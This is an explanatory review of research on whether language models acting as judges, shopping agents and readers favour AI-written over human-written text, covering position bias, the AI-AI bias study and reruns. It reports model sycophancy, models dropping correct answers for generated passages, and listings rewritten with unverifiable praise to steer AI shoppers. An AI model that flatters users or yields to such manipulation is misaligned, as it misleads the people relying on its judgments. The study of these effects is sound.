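# Are language models swayed more by AI-written arguments than by human-written ones?

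## What does it mean for a model to be swayed by AI writing?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write from huge collections of text. Most people know them for writing text, through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies and researchers also use them to read text, such as a job application, a product page or another model's essay, and then pick an item, give a score or answer a question. A model used this way is a *reader model*. Other models now write much of what reader models read, which raises the question of whether AI-written text sways them more than human-written text does. "Sways" can mean several things, and experiments that look alike often measure different ones.

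### Where models already read

Grading is the best-documented use. Chatbots get open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as a travel post about Hawaii, and human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 do the grading instead. Its verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. A reader model used to score or compare texts is called a *judge*. The use of judges has spread quickly since then, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) notes that developers also use judges' verdicts to train new models, so a judge's preferences can pass into the models it grades.

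Hiring has moved fast too. The recruitment-software company Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. By the account in The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), AI filters now reject the vast majority of applications. (Greenhouse sells AI interviewing as the fix, so its survey is not disinterested.)

Shopping is further behind. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction. Even so, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders had already tailored product information, prices or offers for decisions made by machines.

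Models also read one another's writing. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange their reasoning on a question and try to agree on an answer, so nearly all the text each one reads is AI-written. Other models review claims for accuracy, and if they are swayed, they may accept a false claim. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which judges chose a known falsehood over the truth after a one-round debate, when the debater delivered the falsehood confidently.

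### Choosing, scoring and changing an answer

A shopping agent *chooses* among items described in text. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, showed shopping agents eight products at a time and recorded which one they put in the cart. They then had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description. That product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model doing the shopping, though the gain was statistically significant in only a quarter of the experiments. The rewriting agent had also seen competitors' sales data, so the experiment tested targeted copywriting more than AI prose itself.

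A judge *scores* the text itself, either by giving it a mark or by comparing it with a rival text.

The remaining outcome is a *changed answer*, which the experimenter measures by recording the reader's view before and after presenting an argument. The AI company Anthropic did this with people in 2024. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. The difference between the two ratings was the measure of persuasion. As a control, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed.

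*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion for models without reference to beliefs, since models lack mental states in the human sense. The reader model first answers a question, giving *y*<sub>B</sub>. It then reads a message arguing for a different answer, *y*<sub>A</sub>, and answers the question again. Persuasion succeeds only if the new answer is *y*<sub>A</sub>, so a switch to a third answer doesn't count. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which persuasion succeeds.

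Only this last outcome is persuasion in the strict sense. Noels and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction, and a change requires a starting point. They treat ratings of how convincing a message is as a proxy, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. Choosing is a borderline case. A purchase can count as changed behaviour if it is compared with what the buyer would otherwise have done, but in the usual experiment a model sees two descriptions once and picks one, so it has no earlier choice to change.

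Rating an argument as persuasive is different from being persuaded by it. On *ChangeMyView*, an online forum, people post an opinion, invite replies and publicly mark any reply that changed their mind. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared AI-written replies with human replies that had earned this mark. They judged the AI reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. But the human replies had already changed a view, while the AI replies were never shown to the poster, so the 83% measures only what crowdworkers expected to persuade.

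Models show a gap as well. Kim and Khashabi took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed each model its rival's reasoning in two ways. In one, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the more accurate. In the other, it read the rival's reasoning as a user's objection to the answer it had just given. Across eight models, the rival answer won 43.6% of the time side by side and 56.1% of the time as an objection. It won more often as an objection with seven of the models and less often with GPT-4o mini. Because the argument was identical in both settings, a model's verdict on an argument as a judge does not reliably predict how often the same argument would change its answer.

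Researchers still rely on choices and scores. Neither requires measuring the model's answer before it reads the argument, and a forced choice always produces a result, whereas many arguments don't change a model's answer. Choices and scores are also closer to the jobs that models do. For example, a model that screens job applications has no earlier judgment of the applicant to revise.

### Which authors to compare

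"More than human-written text" can refer to three different comparisons, and a model could show an effect in any one of them without showing it in the others.

One comparison is between AI and human authors, and another is between a model's own text and text by a different model. A model might favour its own prose but have no preference between other models' prose and people's, or it might favour AI prose in general, with no special preference for its own. An experiment with only one AI author can't distinguish these possibilities. Zheng and colleagues faced a version of this problem. As a judge, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team concluded that it could not say whether models prefer their own work, partly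 because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

The third comparison is between the true author and the stated one. A *source label* tells the reader who wrote a text, truthfully or not. An experimenter can attach different labels to the same text, and any resulting difference in readers' responses can't be due to the prose. Noels and colleagues cite several experiments in which people found an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as written by AI than when it was labeled as written by a human.

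### Why a preference is not yet a bias

Suppose a judge picks the AI-written text in 70 of 100 pairs. The AI texts may be better, possibly even when the human writers are experts, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests. If they are better, the judge is right to pick them.

The AI text may also be longer. Zhao and colleagues found that adding meaningless padding to an argument raised its persuasion rate from 46.3% to 62.3%, close to the 65.8% achieved with the persuading model's real reasoning. For scoring, however, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in 2026 and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). The two studies also used different models and set-ups, so their results don't contradict each other, but a length effect on one outcome need not carry over to another.

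A judge may also have *position bias*, a tendency to pick the option listed first, or last, whatever it says. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders and taking the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the first position. An unbiased judge scores 0. The 21 judges ranged from 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B), which means that one position won about 69% of the time for Qwen. The bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in that test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a benchmark of summaries, it picked the second text in 794 of the 908 cases where its verdict depended on order, and the first text in one. If an experimenter always listed the AI text second, such a judge would falsely appear to have a strong preference for AI writing.

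The standard remedy for position bias, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the texts, and to count a win only if the same text wins both times. The verdicts this discards are unreliable anyway. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it flipped, which is about chance. Swapping is harder with more than two options. The shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested all favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. Order also matters in debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the judge favoured whichever model spoke second.

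Counting changed answers can also mislead, because some models yield to almost anything. When Kim and Khashabi had the user reply only that the answer should be different, without giving any reasoning, models switched 84.5% of the time on average. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models reversed their stance on political claims after reading opposing arguments. Such a model will shift a great deal in response to AI-written arguments, but just as much in response to human-written ones. For this reason, Bozdag (2025) measures how persuasive a model is separately from how easily it is persuaded.

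Because of these problems, experiments need a *human baseline*: the choices or opinion changes of people who read the same texts. If people also prefer the AI versions, a model with the same preference may only be responding to quality, or at least to human taste. Another model's judgments can't replace people's. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models 3,016 pairs of *ChangeMyView* replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The researchers told each model to play the poster and judge whether each reply had changed its view. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.079 and 0.178 against the real posters. The models agreed with each other considerably more. They also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of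 the arguments that had failed to persuade people, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a quarter. Because the models were role-playing and gave no "before" answer, the study compares judgments about persuasion more than persuasion itself.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. People and a model rate their support for some claims on a seven-point scale, read an argument, and rate the claims again. Half the arguments are AI-written and half human-written. The table gives the average shift toward the argument's position.

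| Reader | AI-written argument | Human-written argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Model | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An experimenter who tested only AI-written arguments would find the model moving 0.7 points further than people (1.2 − 0.5) and might put it all down to AI authorship. But the model also moves 0.3 points further than people on *human-written* arguments (0.8 − 0.5). That part is general persuadability. The extra response to AI authorship is what remains once the human baseline comes off:

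(1.2 − 0.8) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.4

Persuadability and extra response can vary independently. A model that shifted 1.5 points for either author would be far more persuadable than this one, but its extra response would be zero. This model's extra response of 0.4 would also be zero if people had shifted 0.9 points for the AI texts and 0.5 for the human ones, because people would have shown the same gap.

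The subtraction assumes that a point of movement means the same for a model as for a person. Suppose people had shifted 0.6 and 0.4, and the model reacts twice as strongly to everything. It would then shift 1.2 and 0.8, as in the table, and the formula would give an extra response of 0.2 even though the model only reacts more strongly overall. It helps to compare ratios as well as differences before reading much into a small number.

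Even a solid 0.4 doesn't identify the cause. The model may respond to things that people ignore, such as formatting or wording that is familiar to it (low *perplexity*), or it may recognise its own output. Anthropic conjectured in 2024 that models might favour their own arguments or just agree too readily, and the formula rules out only the second possibility. The number also doesn't show that the model made a mistake. If the AI-written arguments contained sound evidence that human readers skimmed past, the model was right to move further. To check this, the experimenter has to use questions with known answers and count how often the model moved toward the correct one.

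## Do models prefer things described by an AI to things described by a person?

The main experiment on this question is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *PNAS*, July 2025). It showed language models two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which to choose. The design comes from research on job discrimination, where employers receive identical applications under different names, such as a Swedish-sounding or an Arab-sounding one. Here the prose varied instead of the name, and the models weren't told who had written which text.

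### How the experiment worked

The human texts were an e-commerce site's descriptions of 109 products, the original abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a competing text for every product, paper and film. The same five models then made the choices, which gives 25 combinations of author and chooser for each dataset.

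The comparison is only fair if both writers had the same facts. For the products, GPT-4 first extracted the features from the human description into a list, leaving out the sales prose. Each model then wrote its own description from the list and the product's title, without seeing the human version. For the papers, the model read the full text minus the abstract and wrote a new one. Without a length instruction, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals, so the team asked for roughly the original word count, which made the lengths about equal. The film comparison is much less controlled. The models got only a title and a year and had to supply the plot from memory, so the two summaries may differ in content as well as in style.

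The team worded the selection prompts like requests that people might make of an AI assistant. The model had to recommend one of two products on a marketplace, one of two papers for a literature review, or one of two films to buy, going only by the plot summary. The team always had it choose an item rather than judge which text was better written. The model answered in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. The team dropped answers with no clear choice. They gave the model every pair twice, with the order swapped.

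For the human baseline, 13 research assistants (six for each dataset) also picked items without knowing who had written the descriptions. The AI-written descriptions they saw came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they could say that they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues define *AI–AI bias* as how much more often models pick AI-described items than people do.

### What models and people chose

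The table shows how often the AI-described item won, averaged over the five models doing the choosing.

| Items | AI author | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

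The product result is by far the strongest. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the models' figures from the team's public records and found that individual models chose GPT-4's product text between 77% and 95% of the time. Even the least enthusiastic model was therefore 41 points above people. Six assistants are a small panel, and a larger one would probably give a figure other than 36%, but it would have to be very different to close that gap. (Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands. All 75 of the rebuilt figures matched the published ones, however.)

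The case for bias is weaker on abstracts. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so much of the models' 78% preference may reflect something that human readers value too. GPT-3.5 picked GPT-4's abstracts 69% of the time, only 8 points above people, which is weak evidence of bias with a panel this small.

The gap is small for films as well, and the film figures vary between runs. In three runs, GPT-3.5 chose between human-written summaries and GPT-4's, and it picked GPT-4's in 54%, 66% and 70% of its valid answers. Invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500 over the same runs. The published result uses the 70% figure. Using 54% instead would lower the five-model average by about 3 points, a quarter of the 12-point gap.

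GPT-4's texts did better than GPT-3.5's on all three kinds of item, with both models and people. Żatuchin detected no extra preference for a model's own text over other models' text.

### How position bias hides a preference

Many of the models also had a position bias. When GPT-4 wrote the AI texts, Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time. Because each pair appeared in both orders, the bias could not create a false preference for AI text, but it could hide a real one.

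Laurito and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that picks the first item 80% of the time, whatever the texts are like. In the remaining 20% of cases, it picks the AI text nine times out of ten. The AI text comes first in half of all comparisons, so it wins half of that 80%, and its total share is:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

A model that chooses by position alone in 80% of cases, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest, scores 58%, which is close to chance. Its recorded first-pick rate would be 90%, because it also picks the first item in half of the other cases. A model with a *recorded* rate of 80% would choose by position in 60% of cases, and with the same preference it would score 66%.

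The masking is large in the real data. Żatuchin examined 27 runs that recorded the order of the texts and counted the items on which the model picked the same position both times, even though the texts had been swapped. Their share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, it stuck to a position on 72% of the items and chose the AI text 63% of the time overall. By the same arithmetic, it must have chosen the AI text on about 96% of the items where it picked the same text twice.

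The 96% may well overstate Llama's preference, because it covers only the items where the text mattered enough to overcome Llama's habit of choosing by position. Its preference may be weaker on the other items. Still, averaging over both orders pulls every score toward 50%, so the table's percentages above 50% are more likely too low than too high.

### Halo effect or better shopping?

In the product test, both descriptions are of the same product, so a chooser that ignored the prose would split its choices evenly. Laurito and colleagues explain the lopsided result as a kind of *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one feature affects the judgment of everything else. On this account, AI-style prose improves the model's assessment of the product itself. They consider this an error, because a description's style is poor evidence of the product's quality.

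The alternative explanation is that models choose products better than people do. Outside an experiment, a clear and complete description may be a sign of a careful seller, and a model may use this cue where a hurried person would miss it. A model that has learned to favor such descriptions would still favor them in a test where doing so doesn't help.

Laurito and colleagues respond by using people's choices as a baseline. They argue that if AI prose contained signs of quality, people would respond to them too, so people's choices put a plausible upper limit on how much quality can explain. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which could be wrong in two ways. Models might catch valid signals that people miss, or people might have a bias of their own, such as a dislike of advertising that sounds machine-made. With GPT-4's product text, models chose the AI version at a rate 39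 percentage points above an even split, while people chose it at a rate 14 points below. The measured bias includes those 14 points, but the experiment doesn't show that people were right to prefer the human-written text.

Other tests of AI shoppers count against the better-shopper account. Allouah and colleagues offered their agents sets of products that were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating. When the difference was 0.1 points, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated product 29% of the time. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had models choose between two software tools from short listings. Adding four kinds of uncheckable praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a checkable specification. Some of the praised tools could not do the task because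 a numeric limit in their listing was too low. Praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, picked these tools from 16% to 51%.

Wang's result also suggests that if the AI-written product descriptions contained more praise than the human ones, that praise, rather than AI authorship itself, could explain some of the preference. Laurito and colleagues did not compare the style of their texts, although they recommend doing so.

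Laurito and colleagues also suggest that the models may be reacting against something in the human texts. Human prose sometimes contains clues to the writer's race, class, gender or nationality, and AI prose mostly doesn't. A model that marks down texts with such clues would appear to favour AI writing, but the cause would be a familiar social bias. The researchers think that this and a separate reaction to AI style probably both contribute.

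### The exchange with Yu

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to *PNAS*, praised the study but questioned its interpretation. Yu argued that because the models were never told who wrote what, they may have been responding to surface patterns of style, in which case calling the result "discrimination" against humans would be misleading. The human texts might also have been less polished, especially any written by amateurs, so Yu suggested testing expert writing or controlling for prose quality. If models have learned what effective communication looks like, their preferences may also reflect efficiency more than prejudice. In that case, it isn't clear whether to correct the models or give more people access to them.

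In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most of the human writing was not amateur work. Online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, but many other sites reuse their summaries. As for effective communication, the team had used human judges because AI text might be better by human standards. They argued that "effective" loses its meaning if it is no longer judged by human readers. If models communicate more effectively with other models than people do, that is the risk the study set out to investigate.

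The two sides nearly agree about style. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may be reacting to typical features of AI prose rather than to authorship itself, but they still regard this as a halo effect that does the same harm to people who write for themselves. The distinction still matters in practice, because if style is the cause, a person can gain the same advantage by having a model rewrite their text. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing this a "gate tax" and worry that it would fall hardest on people who can't afford the best models.

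The reply is more convincing on products than on abstracts. People rarely chose the AI-described products, so a lack of polish in the human descriptions, at least by human standards, can't explain why models chose the AI-described ones so often. But people did favour GPT-4's abstracts over the papers' original ones, so Yu's point about quality may explain much of the models' preference there. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the experiment needs larger and more varied groups of human judges.

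### Whole papers and other texts

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of peer review, model reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. People then compared 15 pairs where the AI paper had the largest lead, and judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper better in 33.3%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, they don't show how often models and people disagree in general. The papers differed in their research as well as their prose, so this test is broader than the one with abstracts.

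*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that models' apparent bias toward AI-assisted papers disappeared among accepted papers. It compared model-written reviews with human reviews for 60 AI-assisted papers and 480 human papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models were generally more lenient than human reviewers, especially toward weak papers. A larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak, so the models seemed to favor them.

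*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models rarely preferred human-written summaries to AI-written ones. Most models favoured the AI summary more strongly when its wording overlapped less with that of human-written summaries. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) investigate the same issue in hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*.

### Newer models

All five models in the *PNAS* experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated it with models from 2025 or 2026. The results may not hold for newer models, because even a minor update can change how a model chooses. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row of a shop page to favoring the top row when Google replaced the preview with the official release.

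*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a rerun. It had five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank ten Amazon listings in response to a shopper's request. Another model then rewrote one listing, with instructions to keep to the facts and make a language model more likely to rank it highly, and the first model ranked all ten again. The test covered 2,000 requests.

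The results depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Rewrites by GPT-5 and by Claude each moved a product up by a little over half a place on average. Rewrites by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, moved it down by about a third of a place, and all five ranking models placed products lower after its rewrites. Rewrites by strong models did not always help either. GPT-5 ranked products slightly lower after Claude or Gemini had rewritten their descriptions.

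Bagga and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite product descriptions with more specific instructions. Asking only for more fluent prose lowered the product's rank with four of the five ranking models, and asking for the style of an advertisement lowered it by between 1.2 and 2.3 places. This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that praise helps. One possible reason is that Bagga and colleagues asked the ranking models to list any products with misleading or manipulative descriptions, which may have made the models more likely to mark down sales talk.

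If these newer models had a blanket preference for AI prose, GPT-4o mini's rewrites should have moved up the rankings. But the experiment can't rule out a weaker preference, or one for only certain AI writers. The ten products differed in features and ratings, so the wording of one description had less influence than it does when both texts describe the same item. The experiment also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have liked the successful rewrites just as much.

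Anyone who repeats the original experiment will still have to deal with position bias. Wang found that GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4 mini chose the first of two identical listings about 86% of the time. In a smaller exploratory test with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first only 21% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, the effect disappeared when one tool clearly did not cover what the task required. Two descriptions of the same product have no such difference between them, so position bias could easily hide a preference for either author.

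## Do AI-written arguments change a model's answers more than human-written ones?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by giving a model both human-written and AI-written arguments and comparing the shifts in its answers with a human baseline. Many experiments have models persuade other models, but few include human-written arguments. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Flips?* that human-written counterarguments are hard to collect at the scale they needed. For *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) took their claims from a public dataset that already contained human-written arguments, but had a model write new arguments.

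The closest evidence comes from experiments with other aims, and they don't all point the same way.

### Anthropic's attempt to replace human readers

The public dataset came from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study, which compared AI-written and human-written arguments. Anthropic chose 28 issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and used a supporting and an opposing claim for each, making 56 claims. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length using four different prompts, one of which let them make up facts and sources. Three people then read each argument and gave the before-and-after ratings described earlier. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, changed readers' ratings about as much as the human-written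 ones did. The average change was slightly larger for the human-written arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also tried the procedure with models in place of the human readers, but the models' scores correlated poorly with people's. Anthropic did not report whether Claude's arguments swayed the models more than the human-written ones did.

It suggested three reasons for the mismatch but reported no tests of them. Models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily (*sycophancy*), or not understand people well enough to judge what persuades them. Only the first would clearly favour AI writers, because sycophancy would help human writers too and a poor understanding of what persuades people could skew the scores in either direction.

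There may also be a duller explanation, which is that the human ratings were noisy. The released data include 795 pairs of people who read the same argument and started from the same rating. Only 52% of these pairs moved by the same amount, and one person's shift explained about 4% of the variation in the other's, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Averaging three readers reduces the noise but leaves a lot of it. By the standard formula, the reliability of a three-person average is:

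(3 × 0.2) / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

The square root of this figure, about 0.65, is roughly the highest correlation that even a perfect model of the average reader could reach. OpenAI models predicted people's shifts from the same data almost as well as one person's shift predicts another's, though they overestimated how much people would shift. A modest correlation would therefore not show that models respond to arguments strangely.

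Later work suggests that sycophancy is a real problem. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that 13 models mirrored the user's view at a median rate of 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% when the user argued for one. Sycophancy isn't inevitable, though, since Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user's arguments only 7.9% of the time and took the opposite side 21.1% of the time.

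Other evidence also suggests that models judge persuasiveness poorly. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of messages from *ChangeMyView*. In each pair, one message had changed the poster's mind. When the models scored each message separately, they gave the successful one the higher score only 54–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues likewise found slight agreement between models and posters on the same forum. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of models persuading models, found that similar kinds of argument convinced people and model readers, but that people gave more weight to factual knowledge. None of these studies compared human with AI authors, so they can help explain why models and people disagree,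 but they don't show that models favour AI-written arguments.

### Debate speeches by people and machines

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of author in *Debatable Intelligence*, but they measured how models scored speeches, not whether models changed their answers. They used 631 speeches that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, its system for debating people. Each speech was about 600 words long and argued one side of a topic such as genetic engineering. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and the other 479 came from six automated systems, some of which stitched together human-written arguments. Fifteen annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how good an opening speech it was for its side, and 23 models rated the speeches the same way.

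Several of the models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The stronger models also ranked the sources in much the same order as people did, but they scored the machine-made speeches lower than people did, whereas a judge with a blanket preference for machine text would have scored them higher. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, close to the annotators' score. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' score.

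The result changed when a newer model, GPT-4.1, wrote 152 speeches on the same topics. All five judges in this part of the study scored these speeches above the expert debaters'. Two of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, come from different companies than GPT-4.1, so a judge's preference for its own writing can't fully explain the scores.

GPT-4.1 may simply have written better speeches. Nobody collected human ratings of them to compare with the judges' scores, and the judges' good record on the older speeches may not carry over to prose of a very different quality. The format may also have mattered, because the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's were composed as text. In Llama's explanations of its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out for coherence and clarity, and a transcript of someone talking is at a disadvantage on both.

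### Two passages with different answers

Experiments with factual questions come closer to measuring a changed answer. Many AI systems search for documents before they answer a question, and some also have a model write a background passage from memory. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied how a model answers when the retrieved documents and the model-written passage disagree.

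For each question, a search system fetched a Wikipedia passage of about 100 words, and a model wrote a passage of nearly the same length. The reader model first answered the question from each passage alone. The researchers kept only the questions for which exactly one passage led to the correct answer. They then showed the reader model both passages in random order and recorded its answer.

When the generated passage had the right answer, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another. When the Wikipedia passage had the right answer, GPT-4 was correct only 18% and 19% of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also strongly favored generated passages. The models favored passages written by other models too, though usually less than their own.

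One possible reason, unrelated to AI prose itself, is that the generated passage may repeat an answer the model would already have given. Suppose a model has incorrectly learned that a film came out in 1994. If it writes a passage about the film, it will probably include that date. When it later reads that passage beside a Wikipedia passage that gives 1995, the generated passage seems to confirm 1994. But the passage only repeats the model's own mistake and hasn't changed its answer.

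To test this, Tan and colleagues also asked the reader each question without any passage. They then kept only the questions where the answer from memory, the answer in the generated passage and the answer in the Wikipedia passage were all different. In one such test, with 457 questions where Wikipedia was right, GPT-3.5 adopted the answer in its own generated passage 67.8% of the time and the Wikipedia answer 12.9% of the time. It stuck to its answer from memory less than 1% of the time. The researchers summarise such results with a score that runs from −1 (always follows the retrieved passage) to 1 (always follows the generated one):

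(67.8 − 12.9) / (67.8 + 12.9) = 0.68

The score was 0.66 before they removed the questions where two of the answers matched, so agreement with the model's memory can't be the main cause. A generated passage might still match the model's second-best guess. But GPT-3.5 also strongly favoured passages by Llama 2 13B, with a score of 0.63, and for second-best guesses to explain that, the two models would have to share many of them.

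This filtered test comes closest to the missing experiment. The model gave an answer, then read a human-written and an AI-written text that each supported a different answer, and it nearly always abandoned its original one. But the texts supplied facts rather than arguments, and the test had no human readers for comparison.

Besides having different authors, the texts differed in how much wording they shared with the question. The generated passages shared more because a model had written each one for that question. On one question set, the overlap was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for Wikipedia passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader's preference for generated passages generally grew as this gap widened.

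The Wikipedia passages were also fragments, because search systems usually cut articles into pieces of a fixed length. Tan and colleagues had models write longer texts and cut those short too. This lowered the preference score on one question set from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 13B, so much of the AI advantage came from how the passages were prepared. A person who wrote a complete passage in reply to the question might have the same advantage, but the experiment included no such passages.

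### What happens when the facts are the same

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, made a fairer comparison and found that authorship had almost no effect. (Retrieval-augmented generation means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B reword human-written passages without changing the facts. They then put a false answer into either the human or the AI version and had a model answer the question using both.

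The table shows how often the reader followed the passage with the true answer. Both question sets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, contain real queries from people.

| Reader | Question set | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
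| Llama 2 70B | MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

The last two columns never differ by more than 0.7 points. If AI wording made an answer more convincing, the last column would be clearly higher. For these two models, this is the best evidence that AI prose by itself does little to change an answer.

The same models did favour AI text when they rated the quality of each passage from 1 to 5, and both scored the AI versions between 0.13 and 0.37 points higher than the human ones. When they instead rated how suitable each passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5's preference disappeared, while Llama's remained. So a model can rate AI-written text higher without relying on it more when it answers.

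GPT-3.5 followed a false generated passage most of the time in one experiment and a true human passage about 70% of the time in the other, most likely because the generated passages were written to fit the question in the first experiment and only reworded in the second. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested this explanation on a sample of 100 passages by having models write new ones directly from the question and its answer. GPT-3.5 reported relying on these passages, rather than the human-written ones, 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. For Llama, the figures were only 38% and 57%, so the effect of tailoring passages to the question varies by model.

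The kind of error probably matters too. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the false passages contained a model's own mistakes, often ones that the model reading the passages lacked the information to catch. In the rewording experiment, the researchers inserted the false answers, and GPT-3.5 could already answer many of the questions correctly. On the rest, it followed the true passage only about 59% of the time.

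All of the readers in these two experiments are from 2023, and newer models may weigh conflicting sources differently.

### When people argue with a model

Human arguments can move models. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) recruited 266 people to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for children. Some participants debated a chatbot that took a position on the topic, and others read a fixed statement by a model. The researchers recorded the views of both the people and the chatbot before and after.

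Participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stated position moved substantially toward theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Either side was most likely to change its stance in exchanges where the participant told a personal story.

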